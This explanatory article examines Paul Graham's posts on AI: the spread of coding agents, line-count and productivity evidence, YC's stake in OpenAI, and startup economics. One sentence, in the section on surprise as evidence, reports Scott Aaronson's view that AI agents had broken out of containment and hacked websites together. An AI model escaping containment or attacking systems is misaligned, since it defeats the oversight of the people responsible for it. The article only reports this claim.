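# Paul Graham's posts on AI progress, AI startups and AI risk

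## Who Paul Graham is and why his posts on AI are read

Paul Graham is an English-American programmer, essayist and investor. In 2005 he co-founded Y Combinator (YC), a startup accelerator that gives young companies money and advice in return for a share of ownership. YC was an early investor in Airbnb, Dropbox, Stripe and Reddit. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Graham has posted on Twitter (now X) about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rival Claude. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language and code.

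Many of the posts are about the model companies, which build the leading LLMs (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), or about startups that build products on their models. Others are about programming, especially coding agents, which are LLM-based tools that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision.

People read Graham on AI because he has programmed for decades and because founders tell him what they are doing before most other people hear of it. He is not an AI researcher, and he has a financial stake in the field and friends who work in it.

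### Lisp, Viaweb and spam

Graham earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell and a doctorate in computer science at Harvard, and studied painting in Rhode Island and Florence. Programmers first knew him for two books, *On Lisp* (1993) and *ANSI Common Lisp* (1995). Lisp is a family of programming languages that dates from the late 1950s and that AI researchers favoured for decades. Graham later designed two Lisp dialects, Arc and Bel.

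In 1995 Graham and the computer scientist Robert Morris started Viaweb, which let merchants build and run online shops through a web browser. Yahoo bought it in 1998 and turned it into Yahoo Store. Y Combinator's *People* page describes Viaweb as the first company to sell software as a service, and O'Reilly's *Paul Graham*, a publisher's biography, calls Yahoo Store the first web-based application. Neither source is impartial, but Viaweb was certainly an early web software company.

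His closest brush with machine learning came in 2002, with a method for filtering spam. Most filters of the time relied on rules that somebody had written by hand, such as "block messages with this phrase in the subject line". Graham's program instead took one pile of spam and one pile of legitimate mail, counted how often each word turned up in each pile, and worked out from the counts a probability that a message containing that word was spam. For a new message it picked the most telling words, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and combined them by a form of Bayes' rule:

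P(spam) = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

Two words with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a combined probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 97%. A few moderately suspicious words are therefore enough to identify spam with near certainty, and the filter adapts as spammers change their vocabulary. Researchers had published statistical filters in 1998, so the word "discovered" on YC's page gives him too much credit. Both biographies also say his version inspired the filters that followed, which is easier to defend. LLMs also learn from examples of text, though their methods have little in common with a table of word counts.

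Graham began publishing essays on his website in 2001, on programming, startups, wealth, schools and writing. The site now gets around 25 million page views a year. He collected some of the early essays in *Hackers & Painters* (2004) and also created Hacker News, a discussion site that YC still runs. The technology journalist Steven Levy called him a "hacker philosopher". Garry Tan, who runs YC today, said in an interview at the Economic Club in Washington that the essays had inspired his generation of startup founders. Many people who see Graham's two-line posts on AI have been reading him for years, and some started companies partly because of him.

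### How Y Combinator works

YC funds startups in groups called batches. It now runs four batches a year, each lasting about three months, according to Altss' *Y Combinator*, an entry in a database of investors. Each batch ends with Demo Day, when the founders present their companies to outside investors. Demo Day is now also quarterly, as the investor Nate Bosshard discussed on the podcast TBPN.

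YC receives about 80,000 applications a year for roughly 800 places, and the founders it shortlists get a ten-minute interview. In July 2023, Graham said on Conversations with Tyler, the podcast of the economist Tyler Cowen, that the interview is in effect the first ten minutes of the programme, in which the partners start working on the idea with the founders and see how it goes. He thought seven minutes would be enough, because interviewers rarely change their minds after that, but added that this did not make them right. YC keeps a list of the successful companies it turned down. One of them sent mass emails for businesses. Morris read its application first and gave it a C with the comment "spam company", and under the rules at the time nobody else looked at it. The company later went public. Since then, at least two people have read every application.

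The terms have grown with the programme. Ralston (2020), in *A New Standard Deal*, recalled that YC originally gave about $20,000 for 6% of a company. It now invests $500,000, in two parts, which Nathoo, in *The Y Combinator Deal*, sets out:

- $125,000 buys a fixed 7%.
- $375,000 buys a further stake whose size depends on the best terms the startup gives other early investors. If those investors value the company at no more than $15 million, the $375,000 becomes 2.5%.

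In that example YC would own 9.5% before later investors dilute it. YC also has the right to invest more in later rounds to keep its share from shrinking. It makes both parts of its investment through a contract called a "safe", under which an investor pays now and receives shares when the company first sells stock at an agreed price.

Most of these stakes end up worth little. Graham told Cowen that half of such companies fail completely and that investors accept this because the survivors sometimes bring astonishing returns. An accelerator therefore does best by owning small stakes in a great many companies, which also means its partners see many startups. When Graham stepped down as YC's president, Mangalindan (2014) wrote in *Y Combinator’s Paul Graham* that few people in Silicon Valley could claim to have met, advised and funded as many young businesses.

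YC is a good place from which to follow AI. Founders arrive before their products are public, and a new group comes every few months, so a partner can see when startups are getting smaller or faster, or are all attempting the same thing. Founders are also often the first to use a new tool seriously, since they have no old systems to protect and little money for staff. About 90% of the companies in the spring 2025 batch worked in AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (2025), a summary of an interview with Tan. Around 30% of companies change their idea partway through a batch, and Tan said that AI tools had made it faster to build, test and start again.

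Y Combinator gives Graham a poor view of the rest of the economy. Hospitals, insurers and banks with forty-year-old computer systems don't apply to it, and it accepts only about one applicant in a hundred. Graham therefore learns from its startups how AI works for young, very able and unusually keen users. Their experience may well be an early sign of how AI will work for everyone else, but it isn't enough to establish that.

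Graham also relies more on second-hand information about startups than he used to. YC lists him as "Founder, Retired", and he lives in England, where by 2023 he had funded a couple of startups himself. When Cowen asked him that July whether great young founders had become rarer, Graham did not know, but said he would find out when he went back to YC in the summer to talk to founders and partners.

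### His ties to AI companies

Graham has kept ties to YC since retiring. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the June 2025 interview, Tan named him as a member of YC's board, along with his wife and co-founder Jessica Livingston, Brian Chesky of Airbnb and the YC lawyer Carolynn Levy. YC's first board, called its "board of overseers", included Livingston but not Graham when VentureBeat reported its membership in 2014, so he presumably joined later. The evidence for his seat is this summary rather than a company filing, but Tan is in a position to know.

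Since nearly all of a recent YC batch works in AI, anything that raises the value of AI startups raises the value of what YC owns. Its most valuable AI holding may be its stake in the model company OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was running YC when OpenAI began, and he says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that it started as "one of six YC research projects". YC still owns about 0.6% of the company, according to one unnamed source cited by the technology blogger John Gruber (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and had just filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. At that valuation, a 0.6% stake would be worth about $5.1 billion.

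Gruber concluded that Graham "personally has billions of dollars at stake", which goes further than the evidence. The 0.6% belongs to YC, and Gruber gives no figure for Graham's share of YC's holdings. That share is presumably worth a lot, but the amount doesn't seem to be publicly known.

The two organisations have since drawn closer. In May 2026 Altman offered every startup in the current batch $2 million worth of OpenAI tokens in exchange for equity, as TechCrunch's *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026) reported. Model companies bill for the use of an LLM by the token, a small unit of text. With about 169 startups in the batch, the offer was worth about $338 million at face value. The equity each startup gave up would depend on its valuation when it next sold shares at a set price. A company then worth $20 million would give up roughly 10%, and one worth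 $100 million would give up 2%. Startups that accept have a reason to build on OpenAI's models.

Altman was a founder in YC's first batch, spent years around its office, and succeeded Graham as president in 2014 at Graham's urging. Altman says that he had not wanted to be an investor, and that Graham persuaded him by saying that running YC was closer to running a company. Graham told Cowen in 2023 that Altman was a technical person who was also "very formidable".

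Accounts differ on how Altman came to leave YC. Graham wrote in a 2024 post that YC asked Altman to choose between YC and OpenAI once OpenAI planned a for-profit arm with him as its chief executive, and that YC would have been content with either choice. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in *The New Yorker* that Graham had said in private that YC removed Altman because its partners mistrusted him, and had told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham denied the removal in new posts that week. He remembered a narrower remark, that Altman had assured him the partners were happy and so was "either out of touch or lying to us". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), Gruber's commentary on the dispute, reproduces both sides. Gruber noted that Graham had defended his account of events without ever calling Altman trustworthy.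 That is a fair reading of the posts, but not vouching for Altman is weak evidence of what Graham thinks of him.

Money is the most obvious of several things here that could bias Graham's judgement. His posts reach the people YC wants as applicants, so good news about startups also helps YC recruit, even if he doesn't intend it. The founders who talk to him know who he is and have good reason to tell him their best numbers. Graham also told Cowen that there is a skill to taking an idea and asking how it could be bigger, and compared himself to a fitness instructor who tells people to push harder without any effort of his own. After doing this for most of twenty years, he may do it out of habit when he judges a technology.

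Graham's financial interests in AI conflict, however. YC's stake in OpenAI gains if the model companies keep most of the profit from AI, while its hundreds of small holdings gain if the startups do. Readers therefore can't tell just from his being an investor which way his views on who will profit might be biased.

An investment can also be evidence of sincerity. In the same interview, Cowen suggested that Patrick Collison, the co-founder of Stripe, had obviously been a star at twenty, and Graham replied that anyone who claims to have known it early should "show me the equity". By that standard, YC's portfolio shows at least that its partners believe what they say about AI. Gruber thinks the OpenAI stake does not invalidate Graham's opinion of Altman and objects only that journalists who quote Graham should disclose it. The same applies to Graham's posts on AI generally. When others can check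 a claim, such as one about how much code programmers now produce with AI, the check matters far more than his motives, which matter most when he is the only witness.

### What the posts are like

Graham is often the only source for what he reports. Many of his posts are replies to somebody else or reports of what a founder has just told him, and he usually doesn't name the founder or the company. The posts are brief, sometimes a single sentence, which leaves no room for a method or a comparison. When Cowen asked what he was better at than other people, Graham said he could tell whether founders understood a technical idea or had only "a reading-the-newspaper level of understanding". He is therefore probably harder to bluff than most listeners, but a founder who understands the technology can still overestimate what it has done for the company.

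Graham's record on AI is short, so the lack of a post on some question doesn't suggest that he has privately made up his mind about it. He readily says when he has no view, as he did several times in his hour-long conversation with Cowen, including on what AI regulation should look like.

Some of the dated posts, by subject:

- **December 2022:** the reaction to ChatGPT, in the days after its release.
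- **August 2023:** the range of problems AI can solve, a post that Fortune covered on 12 August.
- **April 2024:** a word that gives away AI-written email.
- **May 2024:** Altman's departure from YC.
- **August 2025:** a founder's daily output of code with AI, and which jobs are safest from it.
- **April 2026:** Altman's departure again, after the *New Yorker* article.

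## How far AI has come and what it means for programmers

Graham puts LLMs in the same class as the early steam engine. As evidence, he cites the kinds of people AI has surprised, history, and, increasingly, what programmers tell him about their output.

### Surprise as evidence

In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Graham posted that the reaction was striking because the people blown away by it were not the kind who get excited by every new gadget. He concluded that something big was clearly happening. In August 2026 he made a related point, that people who work in the field were the most surprised.

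The 2022 argument is sound within limits. To use invented numbers, suppose an enthusiast raves about 90% of important new products and 80% of trivial ones. The enthusiast's praise barely changes the odds that a product is important, multiplying them by 90/80, or about 1.1. Praise from someone who raves about 50% of important products and 5% of trivial ones multiplies the odds by ten. Asking who was impressed was a reasonable shortcut in ChatGPT's first week, when hardly anyone had tested it properly.

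Surprise among insiders is a different sort of evidence. An outsider may be surprised only because they hadn't been following AI, but an insider knows the earlier models and often the unreleased ones. If insiders are surprised, progress has probably been faster than well-informed people expected. If progress keeps exceeding their expectations year after year, their forecasts are too low, since unbiased forecasts would be too high about as often as too low.

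ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even OpenAI, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted when he linked to a news report on the launch. OpenAI had released it mainly to avoid being upstaged, and two months later it had more than 30 million users. The company already knew what its model could do, so the surprise was how much the public wanted to use it.

Some insiders also saw it coming. In 2019 Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, predicted that within a decade a computer would match or beat the best human mathematicians at solving problems. In 2022 he moved the date up to 2026, according to a newspaper report quoted in *independence day 2046* (2023). Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, write in *Mathematics of the Future* that LLMs became able to do mathematical research in 2026, and can now produce a decent result within an hour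 with little or no human help. That falls short of matching the best mathematicians, but Szegedy's prediction was much closer than most. Insiders like him aren't surprised by the progress, so anyone who judges the field by those who are will undercount them.

Past surprise is also weak evidence of how far AI will go from here. If anything, it is a reason to trust insiders' forecasts less in both directions, including any new, more excited ones. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, an essay about a prominent AI sceptic, cites its author's earlier review of futurists' predictions, which found that both their reasoning and their results were generally wrong. The essay's more modest rule is that people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably wrong.

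A better test is whether AI has passed thresholds that people set in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named the same warning signs: AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites together, and AI solving major mathematical problems. By September 2026 he thought all of this had happened. A weakness is that he is relying on his memory of what his colleagues believed, but whether the events happened doesn't depend on how anyone felt about them.

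### Sceptics and outdated models

In October 2026 Graham shared a passage complaining that sceptics judge AI by outdated models. Szegedy probably wrote this one too; his essay on the future of mathematicians, *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?* (2026), came out on 3 October.

Mathematics is a good test of the complaint. In mid-2026 *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", while granting that they produced stunning results at the level of PhD researchers. By October that verdict already looked doubtful given what Etingof and Gerovitch described. The article was current when it appeared, since it discussed an OpenAI result from that May, but its verdict went out of date within months. The complaint is fairer when applied to someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and never went back.

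It can also become an excuse, because enthusiasts can dismiss any failure by saying it came from last year's model. Sceptics can likewise respond to any success by changing the test, a habit Aaronson calls a "neverending shell game". Saying which model failed at which task, and when, avoids this. These details matter a good deal for the evidence on programming, because experiments take months to run and the tools change in the meantime.

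### Beam engines and browsers

In a post that begins "Prediction:", Graham wrote that existing LLMs may turn out to have limits, but AI has too much momentum for them to hold it back. His main historical comparison is between LLMs and beam engines, which had a narrow range of uses but "were enough to set off the Industrial Revolution." Copies of the post are undated, but it is probably from 2025 or earlier, because a commentary by Aigazine treats GPT-5 and Claude 5 as models that might yet reach some milestone.

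Thomas Newcomen built the first successful beam engine in 1712, to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure drove the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a large rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. The engine wasted so much fuel that it was practical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. It was worth its cost there, which gave engineers a reason to improve it. James Watt patented a design that used far less fuel in 1769, and by the 1780s his firm was selling engines that could turn wheels in factories. Locomotives came after 1800, because they needed high-pressure steam.

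Programming has been to LLMs something like what coal mines were to steam engines. Compilers and tests catch many mistakes within seconds, so even an unreliable tool can be worth using. Engines helped to raise more coal, which fuelled more engines, and coding agents now similarly help programmers at the model companies build the next models. Graham's prediction could hold even if today's LLMs aren't enough, as long as they bring in enough money and interest to support whatever comes next. LLMs can now do mathematical research, which is the kind of improvement he was betting on.

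The history is less tidy than the post. Many of the early textile mills ran on water, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam contributed little to British productivity growth before about 1830, more than a century after Newcomen. It would be safer to say that beam engines began a line of machines that later transformed industry. Graham also picked a technology he knew had succeeded. Supersonic airliners had plenty of momentum and government money in the 1960s but never came into wide use.

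The prediction has no timescale either, and most of the disagreement about AI is over speed. In *big tech transitions are slow*, Roots of Progress notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that the change to an economy built on AI will take decades. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view that AI will soon automate AI research and then change the world far faster than electricity or the internet did. Either outcome would fit Graham's post.

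The other obvious comparison is the early web, which Graham knew firsthand from starting Viaweb in 1995. In the web's first years, nearly everyone thought the browser was the product that mattered. Netscape led the browser market from 1994 until Microsoft used its control of Windows to take it. But the most important software turned out to be the search engine, and Google won. Battelle (2025), in *Is OpenAI Today’s Netscape?*, takes this account from the investor Fred Wilson, who asks what people might be missing now by concentrating on chatbots. Someone who was right about the web in 1995 could still have had no idea which product would matter most, and the same may be true of someone who is right about AI now.

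The comparison between AI and the web fails because AI spread differently and has changed more. The web spread only as fast as households bought computers and modems, whereas ChatGPT reached people who were already online. Web pages looked better in 2000 than in 1995 but were recognisably the same sort of thing, while an LLM from five years ago can't do most of the work people now give to LLMs.

### What the line counts measure

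Graham's most specific evidence about AI comes from programmers. In August 2025 he said he had met a founder who claimed to write 10,000 lines of code a day with AI. Graham thought this was probably the upper limit, since the founder was an excellent programmer who knew the tools very well and was working twelve-hour days. He said the code wasn't "bug-filled crap". In February 2026 he posted about a programmer generating a thousand lines an hour.

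Ten thousand lines in twelve hours is about 830 an hour, so the second programmer was only about 20% faster, after six months in which coding agents had improved a great deal. This may mean nothing, since these are anecdotes about two different people. It could also mean that one person can direct and check only so much code in an hour, however fast the model produces it.

On 23 April 2026, Graham (2026) wrote that he asks the startups in each YC batch what percentage of their code AI writes, and that it "passed 75% at least a year ago, maybe two." A year ago is plausible, because in March 2025 the YC partner Jared Friedman said that AI had generated 95% of the code at a quarter of the startups in the batch at the time. Two years ago seems too early, because in spring 2024 most programmers were still using AI to complete lines or answer questions, and agents that write whole features had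 barely appeared.

A percentage like this is good evidence of how startups now write their software, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work. If a team's programmers type *h* lines themselves and AI writes a share *s* of the total, the total is *h*/(1 − *s*), which is four times *h* at 75% and twenty times *h* at 95%. But *h* falls as programmers spend less time typing and more time instructing AI and reviewing its code. A programmer who used to write 200 lines a day and now writes 50, with AI adding 150, has reached Graham's 75% without producing any more code than before.

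All of these numbers are also self-reported, and few of the founders can have counted. The founders also work on unusually favourable projects. In *What do the 12,000 lines per day I write actually do*, a programmer who says he works at that pace observes that people who produce tens of thousands of lines are nearly always starting something new, often connecting to other companies' services, where results are quick to test. Even then, he calls the value of the code uncertain.

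Programmers have distrusted line counts for decades because a bad programmer can use 500 lines where a good one needs 50. Willison (2026) partly disagrees in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*. He argues that there used to be a hard limit on how much code an engineer could produce, so with coding agents the count can sometimes indicate productivity. That seems right for a good engineer who doesn't pad the code and who checks the result, but it isn't right in general. For example, Garry Tan, YC's chief executive, boasted in 2026 of shipping 37,000 lines a day with AI. A developer then inspected the code running in production and found inefficiencies, bloat and beginners' mistakes, according to QOSHE's *Y Combinator’s CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article.

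Programmers spend much of the time AI saves them checking the code it generates. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* points out that when people wrote code by hand, somebody had at least thought about each line while typing it. That is no longer true of generated code, so checking it becomes a separate job.

### Experiments and the Bun port

Controlled experiments don't rely on self-reports, and they have found much smaller gains than Graham's anecdotes describe. Cui and colleagues pooled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that randomly assigned access to an AI coding assistant among 4,867 developers. Developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The assistant was an early one that mostly suggested the next few lines of code.

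In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

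That mistaken belief is a bigger problem for Graham than the slowdown. These were expert programmers judging work they had just done, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. A founder's impression of working ten times faster is hardly safer. (A tenfold gain would be much harder to imagine into existence than a 20% one, so the founder may well be faster, just not by the stated amount.)

METR's later results suggest a speedup instead. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. When METR described these results in February 2026, it said that the true gains were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR decided to redesign the experiment.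 As the tools improve, it gets harder to find programmers who will work without them, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the effect grows. The complaint about outdated models also applies here, since none of these trials tested the agents available in late 2026.

Documented projects are more informative about recent agents. A striking example is the port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described it in July 2026 in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Sumner set up many agents to translate parts of it in parallel, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5. *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) reports that they made 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes) in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. The merged change added 1,009,257 lines.

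That is around 92,000 lines a day with one person in charge, nine times what Graham had called the limit case less than a year before. The port also shows that lines of code are a poor measure of value, since the new Bun has nearly twice as many lines as the old one but does much the same job.

One objection is that a port is the easiest kind of large project to give to agents. The old program defines the correct behaviour, so an agent can translate a piece, run it, compare the results with the original's and try again until they match. A startup building something new has no such reference. Sumner also had resources that few founders have, since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Dix accepts that the old version served as a check but thinks the objection understates the achievement, because anyone who can build a way to verify the result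 can have AI keep refining complex software until it works.

Dix's condition is hard to meet. The agents wrote the port in 11 days and it was merged by the middle of May, but Bun didn't release it until August, after a couple of months of refinement. By that measure, most of the calendar time went into making the code reliable. Even so, three months is very fast for a rewrite of this size, and the result now runs on millions of developers' machines. Graham is right that AI has changed how much software one good programmer can make. The port is much better evidence of this than a line count, but it comes from a project with unusually good checks.

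### Advice to programmers

On 5 August 2025, the same week as his post about 10,000 lines, Graham wrote that AI is good at scutwork, or routine drudgery. Osher's *AI Is Good at Scutwork* (2025) reproduces the post. Graham argued that it may be a mistake to ask which occupations are safest, because what AI does well "in its current form" is a way of working more than a set of jobs. He therefore advised people to avoid scutwork, whatever their occupation. He added that lower-level programming jobs were already disappearing, and advised people to find work that interests them deeply enough to become very good at it, according to Briefly's *Paul Graham's guide to how you can save your job from AI*, a summary of a Business Insider article.

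The job figures mostly support what he says about low-end jobs. *Earning taste and judgment* cites data from the jobs site Indeed, where postings for junior and standard tech roles have fallen 34% since early 2020, compared with 19% for senior and managerial ones. Some of this decline is due to a boom and bust in tech hiring, since the period starts almost three years before ChatGPT. A Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen isolates AI's effect better by comparing workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with less exposed workers. It originally found a 13% relative fall in employment, and a February 2026 update found a 16% fall.

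The advice to follow one's curiosity suits some programmers better than others. *coders after ai* (2026) divides them into a large, quiet group who took up coding as a stable, well-paid career, and a smaller, more visible group who love it for its own sake and who include most startup founders. Graham belongs to the smaller group and spends his time among its members. His advice is little help to someone with a mortgage, and even if everybody took it, it wouldn't create more senior jobs. Beginners also learn a lot from dull work. Osher noted that replies to Graham's post raised the effect on careers, but Graham doesn't seem to have explained how people are to become excellent once AI does the tasks they used to practise on.

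Graham's qualification, "in its current form", may turn out to matter most. The Bun port fits his description of what AI does well, because translating half a million lines from one language to another is scutwork. Proving new theorems doesn't fit it, and LLMs were doing that little more than a year after he wrote. A programmer who followed his advice in 2025 and moved up to harder problems has probably gained some time, though it's unclear how much.

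## Why Graham thinks AI favours startups

Founders are usually warned against building a technology before finding a use for it. In August 2023 Graham posted that AI was "the exact opposite of a solution in search of a problem", because it solved far more problems than its developers had known existed. Mollman (2023) reproduced the post and its follow-ups in Fortune. Graham had noticed that many founders in that summer's YC batch were experts in fields other than AI, and were using AI on problems that their fields had long known about but never quite managed to solve. He gave no examples, but when someone replied that supply chains and procurement badly needed this, he said he had met two startups that day that were working on it.

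Graham concluded that a sudden crowd of AI startups needn't be a fad, because LLMs could make it possible to solve problems people already knew about. For example, a buyer at a factory might receive suppliers' quotes as emails, scans and spreadsheets, all laid out differently. She has known for years that comparing them by hand wastes days, and that no programmer could write rules for every layout. Buyers at other factories would pay for a fix. Once an LLM can read the quotes, she has a product to sell them. If thousands of people were in her position when LLMs arrived, many startups could appear at once.

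OpenAI, by contrast, started with the technology. Its co-founder Greg Brockman recalled that its leaders spent months listing possible uses, perhaps medical or legal, before deciding to ignore the rule about starting with a problem. He said every business works in language, so a tool that improved language work even a little would spread widely.

Graham met only founders YC had accepted, so he wouldn't have seen most of the experts whose attempts failed. His post also explains why many problems became solvable at once, but not why startups should be the ones to profit. The buyer could instead build the tool for her employer, or OpenAI could build it for everyone.

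### AI's share of each batch

About 35% of the startups in Y Combinator's summer 2023 batch worked on AI. In winter 2024, at least 50% of 260 companies did, according to Tan (2024) in *Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch*. Reports on the summer 2025 batch put the share above 90%, and *How Y Combinator's Fall 2025 batch maps the next phase of AI* puts it at 92% for fall 2025. The latest figure is 88% of 198 startups in winter 2026, from *YC’s Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap* by lobstercap, a fund that invests in YC companies.

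The definitions differ too much for small changes in the share to be meaningful. Tan counted companies building around AI "in one form or another", the autumn 2025 figure covers those with AI in their core product, and lobstercap counts those it considers "AI-first". But different definitions alone can't explain a rise from a third to nine-tenths. The overall share is lower because it includes companies YC funded earlier. In May, Y Combinator (2026) listed 1,441 AI startups in a directory of more than 5,000 companies.

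YC has also moved further from office software. Industrial companies made up 4% of the winter 2024 batch by Tan's count and 23% of the summer 2026 batch, according to *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026* (Hamamoto, 2026). That fits Graham's remark about experts from all kinds of fields, although some of those companies may have little to do with AI.

None of this is strong evidence that AI favours startups. The shares show what founders want to build and what YC's partners want to fund, and each group pays attention to the other. Tan's explanation is that YC funds the best founders and many of them are choosing AI. That may be true, but those founders could all be wrong about who will make money.

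### Incumbents and their token bills

On 5 June 2026 Graham posted about large companies that pay for tokens but fail to profit from them. He considered this normal, because newcomers replace such companies.

The cost side of this is easy to see. Developers at companies backed by the investment firm Benchmark spend $3,000 a month each on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its partner Ev Randle said in a podcast interview reported by 董, in *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*. At that rate a company with 1,000 developers would pay $36 million a year. If it keeps all its staff and sells the same products to the same customers, the whole bill comes out of profit. A startup with two developers would pay $72,000, probably less than the salary of the third developer it can now do without. (Two is the median team size in the summer 2026 batch.)

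Electrification offers a precedent too. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories gained little from electricity for decades, because owners used electric motors to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came when they built new factories with a motor on each machine. A startup is somewhat like one of those new factories. But established manufacturers could build new factories too, so this history supports Graham more on how slowly established companies will adapt to AI than on whether startups will replace them.

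Incumbents also already have customers, and AI that makes a product cheap to build makes it cheap for them to copy. Microsoft entered the web browser market late and still beat Netscape.

A more serious problem for Graham is that newcomers also have to buy tokens. Traditional software companies keep 70% to 80% of revenue after the direct costs of providing the product, while many AI companies keep between the low teens and the twenties, according to Fortune's *When the music stops* (2026). Randle accepts that margins are lower and thinks a high margin in an AI product is a bad sign, because it means customers aren't using the AI. He expects much larger sales per customer to make up for the lower margins. Until that happens, large companies' failure to profit is consistent with Graham's view, but also with tokens costing more than they are worth to nearly everyone. Telling these explanations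 apart would require newcomers that are profitable, not just growing fast.

### Competition from the model companies

Startups and incumbents both pay the model companies, whichever of them wins. Investors therefore ask AI founders what they will do if OpenAI or Anthropic builds the same thing. On 8 June 2026 Graham called this question meaningless.

Earlier that year, a startup had impressed him with a good answer to it. Its plan would work even if the model companies "eat all the other markets", according to technbiz's *The “Everything Gets Eaten” Scenario* (2026), a blog post that mostly paraphrases Graham. The startup connects different companies' models so that a customer can send each task to the best or cheapest one. A model company would struggle to offer this because its rivals would have to cooperate. According to the blog, Graham said he had never come across such a robust plan.

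The two posts can be reconciled. If Graham had advised startups for twenty years and met only one that clearly passed this test, an investor who insisted on it would turn down nearly every company, including the ones that will succeed, so the test can't help investors choose. This is probably the best defence of "meaningless", whether or not Graham had it in mind.

The investor's argument still has some merit, because a model company has its newest model before anyone else and gets tokens at cost, while a startup pays full price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a startup charges each customer $100 a month and spends $80 of it on tokens that cost the model company $40 to produce. The model company can sell the same product for $70 and make $30. If the startup matched that price, it would lose $10 a month on every customer.

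The clearest real example is in programming, where Cursor, an AI code editor, built much of its business on Anthropic's models and Anthropic then released a competing product, Claude Code. Anthropic also sells versions of Claude for healthcare and finance, and in April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio to move into drug discovery, according to Galileo Research's unsigned *Anthropic investment memo* (2026). Healthcare was the largest field in YC's winter 2026 batch, with 22 companies. Three startups in that batch described themselves as "Claude Code for" some other line of work, so the investor's question applies to them.

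Lobstercap answers that model companies want products with very broad appeal and can't justify building deeply specialised ones. The healthcare and finance products partly support this. They mostly connect Claude to medical codes, research databases, Excel and market data, and a hospital that wants to automate its billing still needs someone to learn how its billing works. Cursor also shows that a startup can do very well in a market that interests its supplier. Its revenue went from $1 million to $1 billion in two years, according to the title of Carta's *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*.

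However, some founders evidently take the question seriously enough to spend heavily in response. Randle said that many AI software companies are setting up research labs and training their own models to defend themselves against the model companies.

Much depends on what model companies will be able to charge. If open models, which anyone can download and run, reach 95% of the ability of the best ones, Randle expects the model companies to lose much of their power to charge a premium. Startups could then switch supplier, which would make the squeeze in the example above hard to carry out. If the model companies instead get their models to improve themselves, they could keep both their lead and their premium. Nobody can settle which will happen in a meeting with a founder, so Graham has a point about the question as investors usually put it. But a founder should be able to answer the narrower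 question of what a particular customer would lose by switching to the model company's product.

### Growth and valuations

In October 2026 Graham posted that AI startups have high valuations because they grow fast, not because AI is fashionable. He had made the underlying argument before ChatGPT, in the 2021 essay *How People Get Rich Now*, where he wrote that companies had become easier to start and quicker to grow. IBM took 45 years to reach a billion dollars in revenue (in 2020 dollars) and Microsoft took 13, but by 2021 fast-growing companies typically took 7 or 8. The economist Cochrane (2021) quoted this passage. In August Graham (2026) linked to the essay again and gave these changes, rather than tax policy, as the reason economic inequality is growing.

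In posts in March 2026, Graham said that fast growth makes founders "doubly rich". Investors often value a startup at a multiple of its yearly revenue. Growth raises the revenue, and it also raises the multiple because investors are paying for future revenue too. This argument applies to any fast-growing company, and AI is relevant only as the latest thing to speed up growth.

Here is an example with invented figures. Two startups each had revenue of $1 million last year. One grew by 50%, to $1.5 million, and the other tripled, to $3 million. Investors expect each to keep up its pace for three more years and then to be worth five times its revenue. Startups are risky, so they want a return of 50% a year. If revenue multiplies by *g* each year, the multiple they will pay now is

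5 × (*g* / 1.5)³

For the slower startup *g* is 1.5, so the multiple is 5 and the company is worth $7.5 million. For the faster one *g* is 3, so the multiple is 40 and the company is worth $120 million, which is sixteen times as much on twice the revenue.

The faster startup's price of $120 million depends on investors expecting its revenue to reach $81 million. If they decide that it will grow by only 50% a year from now on, its multiple drops to 5 and its value to $15 million, even if it hasn't lost any customers.

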